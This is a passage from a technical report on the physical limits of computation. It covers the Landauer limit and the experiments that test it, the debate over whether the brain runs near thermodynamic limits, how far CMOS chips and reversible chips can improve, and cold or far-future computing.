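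| Unit | Number per second | Per joule, whole brain (20 W) | Per joule, signalling only (10 W) | Per joule, cortical computation only (0.1 W) | Uncertainty in the number (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs needed to match performance | 10¹⁵ | 5×10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 4 |
| Synaptic events | 2.5×10¹⁴ | 1.3×10¹³ | 2.5×10¹³ | 2.5×10¹⁵ | 2.4 |
| Bits carried by spikes | 1.7×10¹¹ | 8.6×10⁹ | 1.7×10¹⁰ | 1.7×10¹² | 1.7 |
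| Bits of behavioural output | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Spread between units (orders of magnitude) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | |

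## The minimum energy for erasing a bit, and how far above it brains and chips run

The previous section estimated how much computation a brain does per joule, which is separate from how much it could do at best. Physics sets a minimum energy, called the Landauer limit, for only one kind of step, erasing a bit. Neurons and transistors both use far more than this, and people disagree about how much of the excess an ordinary machine could avoid.

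### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A one-bit memory needs two physical states that stay distinct. A simple example is a box with a partition in the middle and a single gas molecule inside. The molecule stands for 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left side, wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition, so that the molecule can move through the whole box, and then slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

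The push takes work, because the molecule keeps hitting the piston. A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT ÷ V, and adding up the work as the volume halves gives

work = kT × ln(V ÷ ½V) = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same average energy at the end as at the start because the temperature has not changed. All of the work therefore leaves the box as heat.

The second law of thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit, whatever the mechanism. For equally likely states, entropy is k times the natural logarithm of their number. Erasure merges two possible states into one, so the memory's entropy falls from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

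At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is

1.38×10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules

which is where the earlier figure of about 3.5×10²⁰ erasures per joule comes from. At the brain's 310 K, the limit is 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules, or 3.4×10²⁰ erasures per joule. Much of the literature uses the electronvolt (eV), which is 1.6×10⁻¹⁹ joules. In that unit the limit is about 0.018 eV at either temperature.

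The formula applies when the two states are equally likely and the surroundings are at a single temperature. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says that in general the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy. If a bit is already 0 nine times out of ten, resetting it to 0 takes at least 0.33 kT, less than half the usual figure. An AND gate with random inputs has 2 bits of entropy in its inputs and 0.81 in its output, so discarding the inputs requires at least 1.19 times the Landauer limit.

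### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the limit for about fifty years because the heat from one erasure is tiny. Experiments became possible only when physicists learned to calculate that heat from the recorded path of a single particle and the forces acting on it.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead two micrometres wide, held in liquid by a laser. The laser switched rapidly between two points, creating two wells with a barrier between them (*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, 2025). The barrier was high compared with kT, so the bead stayed in its well and stored a bit. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier, moved the chamber so that the bead drifted towards one chosen well, and raised the barrier again. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) reports that the average heat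 settled at kT ln 2 as the erasure cycles got longer.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) points out that the erasure in this first test was only partial. Their experiment used electrical feedback instead of laser wells, tracking a particle and pushing it as if the wells were there. According to *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2015), it also compared runs that erased a bit with runs that did not, which showed that the heat came from the erasure.

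Later tests used other kinds of memory. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues measured 4.2×10⁻²¹ joules for flipping a nanomagnetic bit at 300 K, about 44 per cent above the limit. In 2018 Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits in molecular magnets at 1 K, where the limit is 300 times lower than at room temperature. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which charge moved across a resistor without erasing any information. Moving the charge released much less energy than kT ln 2, as the theory predicts.

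All these figures include only the energy that goes into the bead or the magnet. They leave out the laser, the sensors and the control electronics, which use vastly more.

### The extra cost of speed

The bead experiments approached the limit only when they ran slowly. A faster erasure has to drag the particle through the liquid, and friction turns the extra work into heat. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work needed to erase a bit in a time t:

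work ÷ kT = ln 2 + a × Var ÷ (D × t)

Var is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, which depends mainly on how far apart the wells are. D is the diffusion coefficient, a measure of how easily the particle moves. With the best possible control, a is between ½ and 2. The extra energy is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time roughly doubles it.

None of the experiments used the best possible control. For slow erasure, a was 10.2 in Bérut's experiment and 5.7 in Jun's, compared with an optimum of about 1.8.

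For a two-micrometre bead in water with wells one micrometre apart, Var ÷ D is about one second. The most efficient erasure lasting 100 seconds would exceed the limit by under 3 per cent, while the most efficient one lasting a millisecond would use about 500 kT. Efficient erasure is this slow because the bead is large. If the bead and the distance between the wells were both a thousand times smaller, erasure could be a billion times faster for the same energy, so one lasting 100 nanoseconds would come within 3 per cent of the limit.

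Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a quantum bit strongly connected to its surroundings. Their result suggests that no erasure can take less time than ħ ÷ kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 K this is 2.5×10⁻¹⁴ seconds, about 40,000 times shorter than one clock cycle of a chip running at a billion cycles per second.

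### A ceiling for the brain

At a minimum of 2.97×10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, the brain's 20 watts allow at most 6.7×10²¹ erasures per second, the bound that Carlsmith's limit method uses. Two of the physicists Carlsmith consulted explained why the true number is probably far lower.

Wolpert accepted the calculation as a rough first upper bound, but said that a rigorous version would need a large research project. Landauer's formula applies to a drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, but the brain constantly takes in new signals while its total entropy hardly changes. Its bits are also correlated over long distances, and its temperature is not uniform. Wolpert also expected the bound to be a large overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon.

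Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls the bound very reasonable but loose in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He compares it to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Kaplan thinks most of the brain's computation consists of information passing between synapses, which needs far fewer than 10²² erasures per second. Simple animals with very few neurons have much the same kind of neuron as humans, so each neuron is unlikely to do an enormous amount of extra, hidden computation.

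Landauer's limit applies only to steps that erase information, so the ceiling would not hold for a brain that computed without erasing anything. Kaplan considers it very unlikely that the brain works this way. Neurons send strong signals to drown out noise, and they rely on diffusion, in which chemicals spread out and mix. Both generate entropy that the brain cannot recover.

The table compares the limit with the energy that brains and chips use. The brain figures come from the previous section, and the chip figures come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all modern chips.

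| Step | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic event, counting only the signal's own energy | 0.5–1.4×10⁻¹⁴ | 2–5 million |
| Synaptic event, counting the whole brain's energy, at one spike per second | 8×10⁻¹⁴ | 27 million |
| Switching a logic gate on a chip | 10⁻¹⁶–10⁻¹³ | 35,000–35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5×10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6×10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
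| Reading a bit from main memory | 5×10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

The last column shows how many bits an ideal machine could erase with the same energy. It does not show how much energy is wasted, because a synaptic event or a FLOP may involve many erasures, though few people think that one synaptic event involves millions. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins in living cells, come much closer to the limit. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that they use only about a hundred times the minimum energy.

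### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain's energy efficiency was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, citing the thousands of ions that neurons pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, argued in an essay that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit. The disagreement matters for AI forecasts because the closer the brain is to the limit, the less room computers have to surpass its efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, responded to Cannell's arguments about reliability, analog signals and wiring.

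Heat can flip a stored bit by knocking it over the energy barrier that separates its two states. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At 300 K, a barrier equal to the Landauer limit gives an error rate of one half, which makes the memory useless. A barrier of 0.1 eV gives about 2 per cent, and 1 eV gives less than one in 10¹⁶. Cannell concludes that a reliable computer must use about 1 eV for each bit it erases, some 50 times the Landauer limit.

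DaemonicSigil replies that a machine needs this energy to store the bit but does not have to turn it all into heat. It has to lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is. The bead experiments support this. The barrier was high while the bead stored its bit, but the experimenters lowered it before moving the bead, and the heat released was close to kT ln 2. DaemonicSigil also simulated erasures with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. Forcing the particle over a raised barrier used about 20 kT, while lowering the barrier first took much longer but used only 0.81 kT, 17 per cent above the limit.

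Cannell had two answers. The first was that 0.81 kT is an average over many runs, which does not give the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably. This misreads the simulation, in which the heat varies from run to run but the erasure fails only once in 10¹⁵ runs. The second was that something has to move the barrier, and that mechanism's parts also need stable positions, at tens of kT each. But the barrier moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its position holds no information that needs erasing.

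Moving the barrier could still waste energy in practice. Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher whose work both sides had cited, later joined the discussion and explained that the figure of about 1 eV was for conventional designs, which throw away the energy of each signal. Other methods can get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy used by the control mechanism, which can be substantial.

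*Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) explains more precisely why reliability takes so much energy in present computers. Their control signals are the same forwards and backwards in time. With such signals, reliable erasure takes far more energy than kT ln 2, and the energy needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Control signals without this symmetry avoid the problem. So Cannell is right that reliability takes extra energy in today's computers, but the laws of physics don't require it.

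In the second argument, Cannell treats each synapse as an analog device that multiplies numbers with up to 8 bits of precision. Such a device represents a number by an amount of electric charge made up of many separate carriers, and the random variation in the carrier count grows with the square root of the count. Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take about 65,000 carriers, which at 0.1 eV each comes to more than 6,000 eV for one multiplication.

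DaemonicSigil points out that computers don't have to multiply in analog form. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers starts with 16 bits, and erasing all of them takes less than 16 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV. If the noise in analog signals turned out to be useful, a digital machine could take randomness from the heat around it, which would also recover a little energy.

Neither number is a good estimate for a conventional computer. The 0.32 eV figure applies to a reversible computer, which can undo all its intermediate steps without loss. The standard layout for an 8-bit multiplier has about 320 gates, and if each one erased about one bit at the Landauer limit, together they would use about 6 eV. Even at Cannell's 1 eV per gate, the total would be 320 eV, about one-twentieth of the 6,000 eV analog figure. That analog figure may also be too high for a typical synapse. Cannell cites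 measurements showing an average precision of around 5 bits, which would take about 1,000 carriers and 100 eV.

Cannell replied that a real multiplier consists of more than its gates. Cannell estimated that a minimal 8-bit multiplier has about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short segments of wire, so a digital multiplication would need about as much energy as an analog one. The argument therefore depends on the minimum energy a wire must use.

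### Whether moving a bit has a minimum cost

Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long. Each tile passes the bit to the next and loses 0.1 to 1 eV. Sending a bit one millimetre would use about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) at 1 eV per tile, and about 10 femtojoules at 0.1 eV. The energy use of real chip wires falls in this range, which Cannell takes as strong support for the model.

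Cannell uses this to calculate the minimum power for the whole brain. A million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits per second at 1 eV per nanometre would need about 1 watt, and the synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain's 20 watts would then be only 10 to 20 times the minimum. That ratio depends partly on the assumed bit rate. At 2 bits per second, the rate in the previous section's estimate, the minimum for the fibres falls to 0.2 watts.

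The tile model has a more serious problem, which is that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why the same reasoning applies to a short chip wire. When the voltage at one end rises smoothly, it rises along the whole wire at practically the same time. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so there are no separate states to merge and Landauer's argument does not apply.

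Byrnes also explains that real wires happen to match Cannell's figure because of a design choice. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Engineers use the transistor's voltage for both because it is much simpler. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so this wastes about 500,000 times as much energy as the signal needs. The resulting loss is about 11 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's lower figure. Byrnes lists several ways to avoid this loss, such as tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches, but doubts that any will reach commercial chips soon.

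An ordinary cable is a direct counterexample. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints a calculation by the forum user spxtr for 100 metres of thick coaxial cable carrying a one-watt signal. The cable turns more than 90% of the signal into heat, but in theory it could still carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, around 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure.

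Cannell accepted that it was a mistake to call the wire energy "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between energy and space. Signals that take up more room can use less energy, but a chip has no room for thick cables. Cannell noted that nerve fibres and copper chip wires use similar amounts of energy per millimetre, although nerve fibres evolved and chip wires were engineered separately. This is some evidence of a shared practical constraint, though not of a law of physics.

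The prize contest invited people to check Cannell's essay. Its organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged that the tile model was probably invalid. Four critics, including DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and spxtr, each won 150 dollars, and Cannell paid part of the prize money.

In comments on DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell also narrowed the main claim to conventional computers, which throw away the energy of their signals. Cannell said the limit had always been the one for these computers, and agreed to add the words "for conventional computation" in future. Cannell accepts that reversible computers could eventually be more efficient than the brain, but doubts they will be practical soon.

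With that qualification, Cannell and Yudkowsky can both be roughly right, because Yudkowsky compares the brain with the Landauer limit and Cannell compares it with the best that conventional hardware could do. The brain uses millions of times the Landauer limit for each synaptic event, which fits Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. The Landauer limit alone cannot settle Cannell's comparison, which depends on engineering.

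### How far ordinary chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues' best estimate of the engineering limit for CMOS chips is 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate assumes 4-bit arithmetic at about room temperature and excludes reversible designs.

The estimate starts with the energy a transistor needs to store a bit reliably and then dissipate, which is between 3×10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A 4-bit multiplier contains about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of them switch in each operation, but a real chip also needs control circuits, so Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP. Multiplying the two ranges gives the energy per FLOP, which implies a limit between 3.3×10¹⁴ and 1.1×10¹⁸ FLOPs per joule, with a geometric midpoint of 1.9×10¹⁶.

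Including the energy used by wires and leaking current lowers the overall estimate to a quarter of that midpoint. Wires matter more now because transistors have shrunk, while the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire at a given voltage has hardly changed in one or two decades. Thinner wires carry signals more slowly, and the insulating materials that would reduce the loss are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

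If an ordinary chip reached its engineering limit of 4.7×10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, each 4-bit FLOP would use 74,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. A 4-bit multiplier has about 64 gates, so even if every gate erased a bit, the chip would still use more than a thousand times the thermodynamic minimum.

Chips have become more efficient since 2023, so they have less room left to improve. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics processors. If that pace has continued, chips at the end of 2026 are a little over twice as efficient as in 2023 and could improve by another factor of about 90, which would take until the mid-2040s. Supercomputers suggest slower progress, since the most efficient machine on the Green500 list does only 1.4 times as much computation per joule as Frontier did in 2023. At that pace, a factor of about 140 would remain.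 Both figures are extrapolated from the 2023 estimate, which is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The same estimate can test Cannell's narrower claim. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain does 5×10¹³ FLOPs per joule. The best possible CMOS chip would be about 90 times as efficient if 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough to replace what the brain does. If the work needs 16-bit numbers, which take about 16 times as much circuitry to multiply, the chip would be only about six times as efficient. The brain would match the best 4-bit chip only if its work is equivalent to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

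## Computers that avoid erasure or run cold

An ideal computer at the Landauer limit can do more computation per joule by erasing fewer bits or by releasing its heat into colder surroundings, where each erasure needs less energy. However, a computer that erases almost nothing has to run slowly or use more hardware, and a very cold one needs an enormous surface to get rid of its heat.

### Bennett's reversible computer

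Ordinary programs constantly discard information. They overwrite old values and let different branches lead to the same next instruction, so the machine's current state no longer determines the previous one. Landauer believed that any useful computer had to discard information. A computer could instead keep a record of every step, but the record would fill its memory, and erasing it before the next job would release the heat that keeping it had avoided.

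In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, how to clear the record without using the energy that erasing it would take. A fixed program produced the record, so running the program backwards can remove it. The computer first runs the program forwards, saving enough information at each step to undo that step. It then copies the answer onto blank memory. Finally it runs the first stage backwards, which removes the entries in the record one by one and restores the original input. The memory then holds the input and the answer, and the rest is blank again.

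Copying the answer also avoids erasure. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett describes copying as adding a number x to a memory cell y that starts at zero. Subtracting x from y undoes the step. A machine can therefore clear one of two identical copies without having to dissipate energy, because the other copy still holds the information.

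Computing this way takes about twice as many steps as usual. The size of the record is a larger drawback, because a job of v steps needs v entries even if the program itself uses only s cells of memory. Bennett proposed splitting the job into n segments and clearing the record after each one, keeping only a copy of the memory. The record then needs v ÷ n cells and the copies need n × s. The total is smallest, at 2√(v × s), when n = √(v ÷ s). A job of 10¹² steps in a memory of a million cells would need two billion extra cells instead of a trillion. Clearing the saved copies takes another backward run, which roughly doubles the number of steps again.

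### What still takes energy

A reversible computer must start with blank memory. Blanking each bit of new memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on computing in the far future. The computer must also keep its input, unless it can work the input out from the answer. Erasing the input to free the space takes the same minimum energy per bit.

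Errors are harder to avoid. Heat occasionally flips a bit, and so does quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross. An error-correcting code can find the flipped bit and move the error to a spare bit. The spare bit then holds a random value, which the machine has to erase before using the bit again. Bennett wrote in 2011 that the thermodynamics of error correction was still at an early stage, so there is no general figure for the energy it requires.

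Moving the computation forward can take energy too. In one idealised design, billiard balls roll across a frictionless table and carry out the logic by colliding, without losing energy. Bennett calculated that the changing tidal pull from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions, ruining the computation.

Bennett's more realistic alternative is the Brownian computer, whose parts jiggle at random in the surrounding heat while a weak force pushes them forwards. The weaker the push, the less energy each step loses and the more slowly the machine advances. The machine wanders back and forth over many steps, and only its average motion has to be forwards. If every step had to finish reliably before the next one began, each would release more heat than erasing a bit does, and the advantage would disappear. Living cells use a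 similar back-and-forth motion to copy DNA into RNA. Bennett (1982) put the energy used by this kind of molecular machinery at 20 to 100 kT per step, which is far less than any chip uses but still above the Landauer limit.

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

On an ordinary chip, a gate abruptly connects a wire to the full supply voltage, and the sudden flow of charge turns energy into heat. Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the supply voltage gradually, so the voltage difference driving the current stays small. Most of the energy can then flow back to the supply for the next cycle. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing these circuits, they trade speed for energy roughly one for one.

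Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in London in 2021, has tested such a circuit in silicon. In May 2025 it reported energy savings of 50 per cent in initial tests (Kahn 2025, *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show*). Its Ice River chip, tested that August, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*).

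Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports the company's "energy-recovery factors" for two parts of the chip, 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If each factor is the energy an ordinary circuit uses divided by the energy Vaire's uses, the savings are 44 and 29 per cent. The adder's saving is close to the 30 per cent in Science News, and it is more relevant because the capacitor array only stores charge.

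A factor of 1.41 is small compared with the remaining gap, since a 16-bit FLOP on an ordinary chip uses about 50 million times the Landauer limit. Ordinary chips improve by as much in about 16 months, at the 2.7-year doubling time that Ho and colleagues found for graphics processors. But the result is useful evidence that a working circuit can recover more energy than the recovery equipment uses.

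Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* that the engineers had kept the first chip's logic simple and concentrated on the resonator, which recycles the energy. The second chip is meant to be competitive in speed, power and area. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the early chips as proofs of concept rather than commercial products, and Physics World's 2026 podcast *Reversible computing could help solve AI's looming energy crisis* still refers to prototypes.

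A full reversible processor would also need extra lines to hold intermediate values and extra steps to clear them. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that a chip converted to reversible logic would take up more area than the original.

Transistors also leak current the whole time, so running more slowly eventually stops helping. As each cycle gets longer, the switching loss per cycle falls but the leakage loss rises, and the most efficient speed is the one at which the two losses are equal. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), to make a design ten times as efficient, engineers would have to raise the ratio of its leakage time to its switching time a hundredfold and then run it ten times more slowly.

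### Why operations per joule depend on speed

Leaving leakage aside, the trade between speed and energy follows from one assumption, that a device's loss per operation is proportional to how fast it runs. Suppose a machine has N devices, each performing r operations per second and losing c × r joules on each one, where c is a constant of the technology. Then

total rate R = N × r

power P = N × r × (c × r) = N × c × r²

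Eliminating r gives

R = √(N × P ÷ c)

The total rate grows with the square root of the power, P, and with the square root of the number of devices, N. Dividing the total rate by P gives the operations per joule, √(N ÷ (c × P)), or equivalently 1 ÷ (c × r). The number of operations per joule for a reversible machine therefore depends on how fast it runs, or on how much hardware and power it has.

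The table shows three machines made from a hypothetical device that loses exactly the 300 K Landauer limit, 2.87×10⁻²¹ joules, per operation when it performs a billion operations per second. Nobody has built such a device. These assumed figures set c at 2.87×10⁻³⁰.

| Devices | Power (watts) | Operations per second | Operations per second per device | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 20 | 8.3×10²² | 8.3×10⁷ | 4.2×10²¹ |
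| 10¹⁷ | 20 | 8.3×10²³ | 8.3×10⁶ | 4.2×10²² |
| 10¹⁵ | 2,000 | 8.3×10²³ | 8.3×10⁸ | 4.2×10²⁰ |

The first machine uses as much power as a brain and does 12 times as many operations per joule as an ideal machine that erases a bit at every step. Giving it a hundred times the hardware at the same power would make it ten times as fast and ten times as efficient. Giving it a hundred times the power with the same hardware would also make it ten times as fast, but only a tenth as efficient.

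*Engines of Parsimony* (Earley 2020), written before Vaire was founded, derives an upper bound that follows the same square-root rule for quantum machines, classical machines with friction, and Brownian computers made of reacting molecules. It also shows how a computer's maximum rate grows with its size. Power enters and heat leaves through the surface, while the number of devices can grow with the volume. The maximum rate is therefore proportional to surface area for a computer that erases bits at every step, and to √(area × volume) for a reversible one. Making a spherical machine ten times as wide multiplies the maximum rate by 100 if it is irreversible and by about 316 if it is reversible, with 100 times the power in both cases.

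### A bound for neural networks

Artificial neural networks, on which current AI models are based, might need very little erasure. In a linear step, each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the results. It then passes each sum through a non-linear function, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (Tkachenko, 2025) argues that only the non-linear steps have to use energy. Light passing through a suitable piece of glass, for example, can carry out a linear step with no minimum energy loss. ReLU, a non-linear step, sets each artificial neuron to on or off, and overwriting the old state erases a bit. The minimum energy is then kT ln 2 for each neuron that changes state.

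Tkachenko applied this to a network with as many neurons as the brain, about 10¹¹, each changing state ten times a second. The network would need 10¹² erasures per second, which takes about three billionths of a watt at body temperature, compared with the brain's 20 watts. We can't infer much about the brain from this comparison, because Tkachenko doubts that such a simple network could match its performance.

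Tkachenko has since revised the paper and dropped the claim about non-linear steps. The current version, *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, models a network as a set of springs, each pulling one neuron towards the value set by its inputs. For any input, the network has exactly one resting position, which shifts smoothly as the input changes, even at the bend in the ReLU function. Moving the network between positions slowly enough takes no net energy. The Landauer limit applies to memories with two or more stable states, so the original bound holds only for hardware that stores each neuron's on-off state as a digital bit.

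Computing quickly still takes energy. Tkachenko estimates a minimum of about kT for each number in the network's widest layer at the fastest useful speed. A language model with 65 billion parameters, run on the springs, would use at least 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token (a word or part of a word). A digital machine at the Landauer limit would use about 10⁻⁸ joules if it discarded 16 bits per operation, and current hardware uses about one joule. The two ideal machines differ mostly because the digital one uses energy for each of some 10¹¹ operations, while the springs use it to move only about a million values.

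Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a small network that recognised handwritten digits. When the input changed faster than the network could settle, the network used less energy, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Unlike using a finished network, training requires storing what the network learns, which takes a few kT per parameter however slowly it happens. The estimates leave out control, measurement and data conversion, which use most of the energy in real machines of this kind. They also leave out attention, a central part of today's language models.

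### Running cold

Cooling a computer saves no energy unless its surroundings are cold as well. The first version of Tkachenko's paper includes a short proof of this. A computer at 3 K in a room at 300 K would use a hundredth as much energy per erasure as an ideal computer at room temperature, but its refrigerator would need 99 times what the computer uses to pump the heat out, so the total would be the same.

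In space, a computer can use the cold of the sky directly, but it can lose heat only by radiating it. A perfect radiator at temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸. Dividing this by the energy per erasure gives the number of erasures that one square metre can support:

erasures per second per square metre = σT⁴ ÷ (kT ln 2) = σT³ ÷ (k ln 2)

At 300 K the result is 1.6×10²³, and at 4 K it is 3.8×10¹⁷, about 420,000 times lower. Wright notes that thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than this division gives, so an ideal machine could do slightly better at either temperature.

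The solar computer in the first section has to radiate the Sun's entire output of 3.83×10²⁶ watts. At 2.73 K, the temperature of the sky, it could not do so at any size, because it would absorb as much heat as it gave off. In a comment on *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a reader calculates that a sphere at 4 K would need a radius of about 0.15 light-years. Including heat from the sky, which the reader leaves out, raises the radius to 0.17 light-years, or about 11,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

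The table gives the size and performance of the sphere at several temperatures. The last column is based on an assumed rate of one event per second at each of the brain's synapses.

| Temperature | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Erasures per second | Erasures per joule | Lead over the brain per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.73 K | impossible | 1.5×10⁴⁹ | 3.8×10²² | 3×10⁹ |
| 4 K | 11,000 | 1.0×10⁴⁹ | 2.6×10²² | 2×10⁹ |
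| 30 K | 170 | 1.3×10⁴⁸ | 3.5×10²¹ | 3×10⁸ |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3×10⁴⁷ | 3.3×10²⁰ | 3×10⁷ |

A sphere at 300 K would be only 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit, but it would perform roughly a hundredth of the original figure for erasures. Each tenfold drop in temperature allows about ten times as many erasures but requires 10,000 times the surface area.

The solid material near the Sun is not enough to build the coldest version. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Spread over the 4 K sphere, the same mass would form a layer thinner than an atom. Even at the speed of light, signals would take about four months to cross that sphere. This is why Wright concludes that a given mass is best used in a small, hot sphere, even though each erasure there takes more energy.

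Some writers have proposed a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright finds that nesting gives little or no advantage for computation. The temperature at which heat finally leaves the system determines how many bits the structure can erase, and a single shell can radiate at that temperature too.

### Waiting for a colder universe

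The background temperature of the universe is falling as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore save its energy for the far future. The temperature will level off at about 2.7×10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years, because the accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation. By then each joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, and the energy in the Earth's mass would allow more computation than burning the whole observable universe would now. Alien civilisations may already be dormant until the universe cools, which could explain why astronomers see none. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the summer.

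In practice a civilisation would gain less than this, because computing would warm it. For a radiator of fixed size, temperature rises with the fourth root of power. Erasures per second therefore grow as P^(3/4), while the total number of erasures from a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4). Using energy 10,000 times more slowly gives only ten times as much computation. Near the lowest possible temperature, a civilisation as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider about 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, which would still allow 10⁹³ erasures.

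Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that Sandberg and colleagues tacitly assume that the entropy of an erased bit must go into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of objects that are not in equilibrium with each other, and these can absorb entropy too.

For example, suppose two flasks each hold one litre of water, one at 350 K and the other at 290 K. An ideal engine running between them could power an eraser, whose waste heat would go back into the cooler flask. By the time both flasks reached 320 K, their total entropy would have risen by about 37 joules per kelvin, enough to offset the erasure of 3.9×10²⁴ bits. No heat would go into the sky, so this number would be the same today or in a trillion years.

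According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation could go on erasing bits in this way until everything it controlled had reached equilibrium. It could then use other matter, even matter with no usable energy, to build a large container, enclose some of the background radiation and put entropy there. Waiting helps only once the civilisation has taken over all the matter it can reach and has nothing left to build with. Bennett and colleagues also object that Sandberg and colleagues count only the energy used to correct errors, although a computer that runs at a finite speed also loses energy to friction. If errors occur at a constant rate, running too slowly lets them build up, so there is a best speed even for a civilisation with unlimited time.

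According to this reply, a civilisation can erase bits now, by using up the differences between objects around it, without reducing what it could gain later from the colder sky. It would still have to wait to collect that later gain of 10³⁰, though one reader of the solar computer post took the reply to mean that no waiting was needed.

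## Computers at the quantum speed limit

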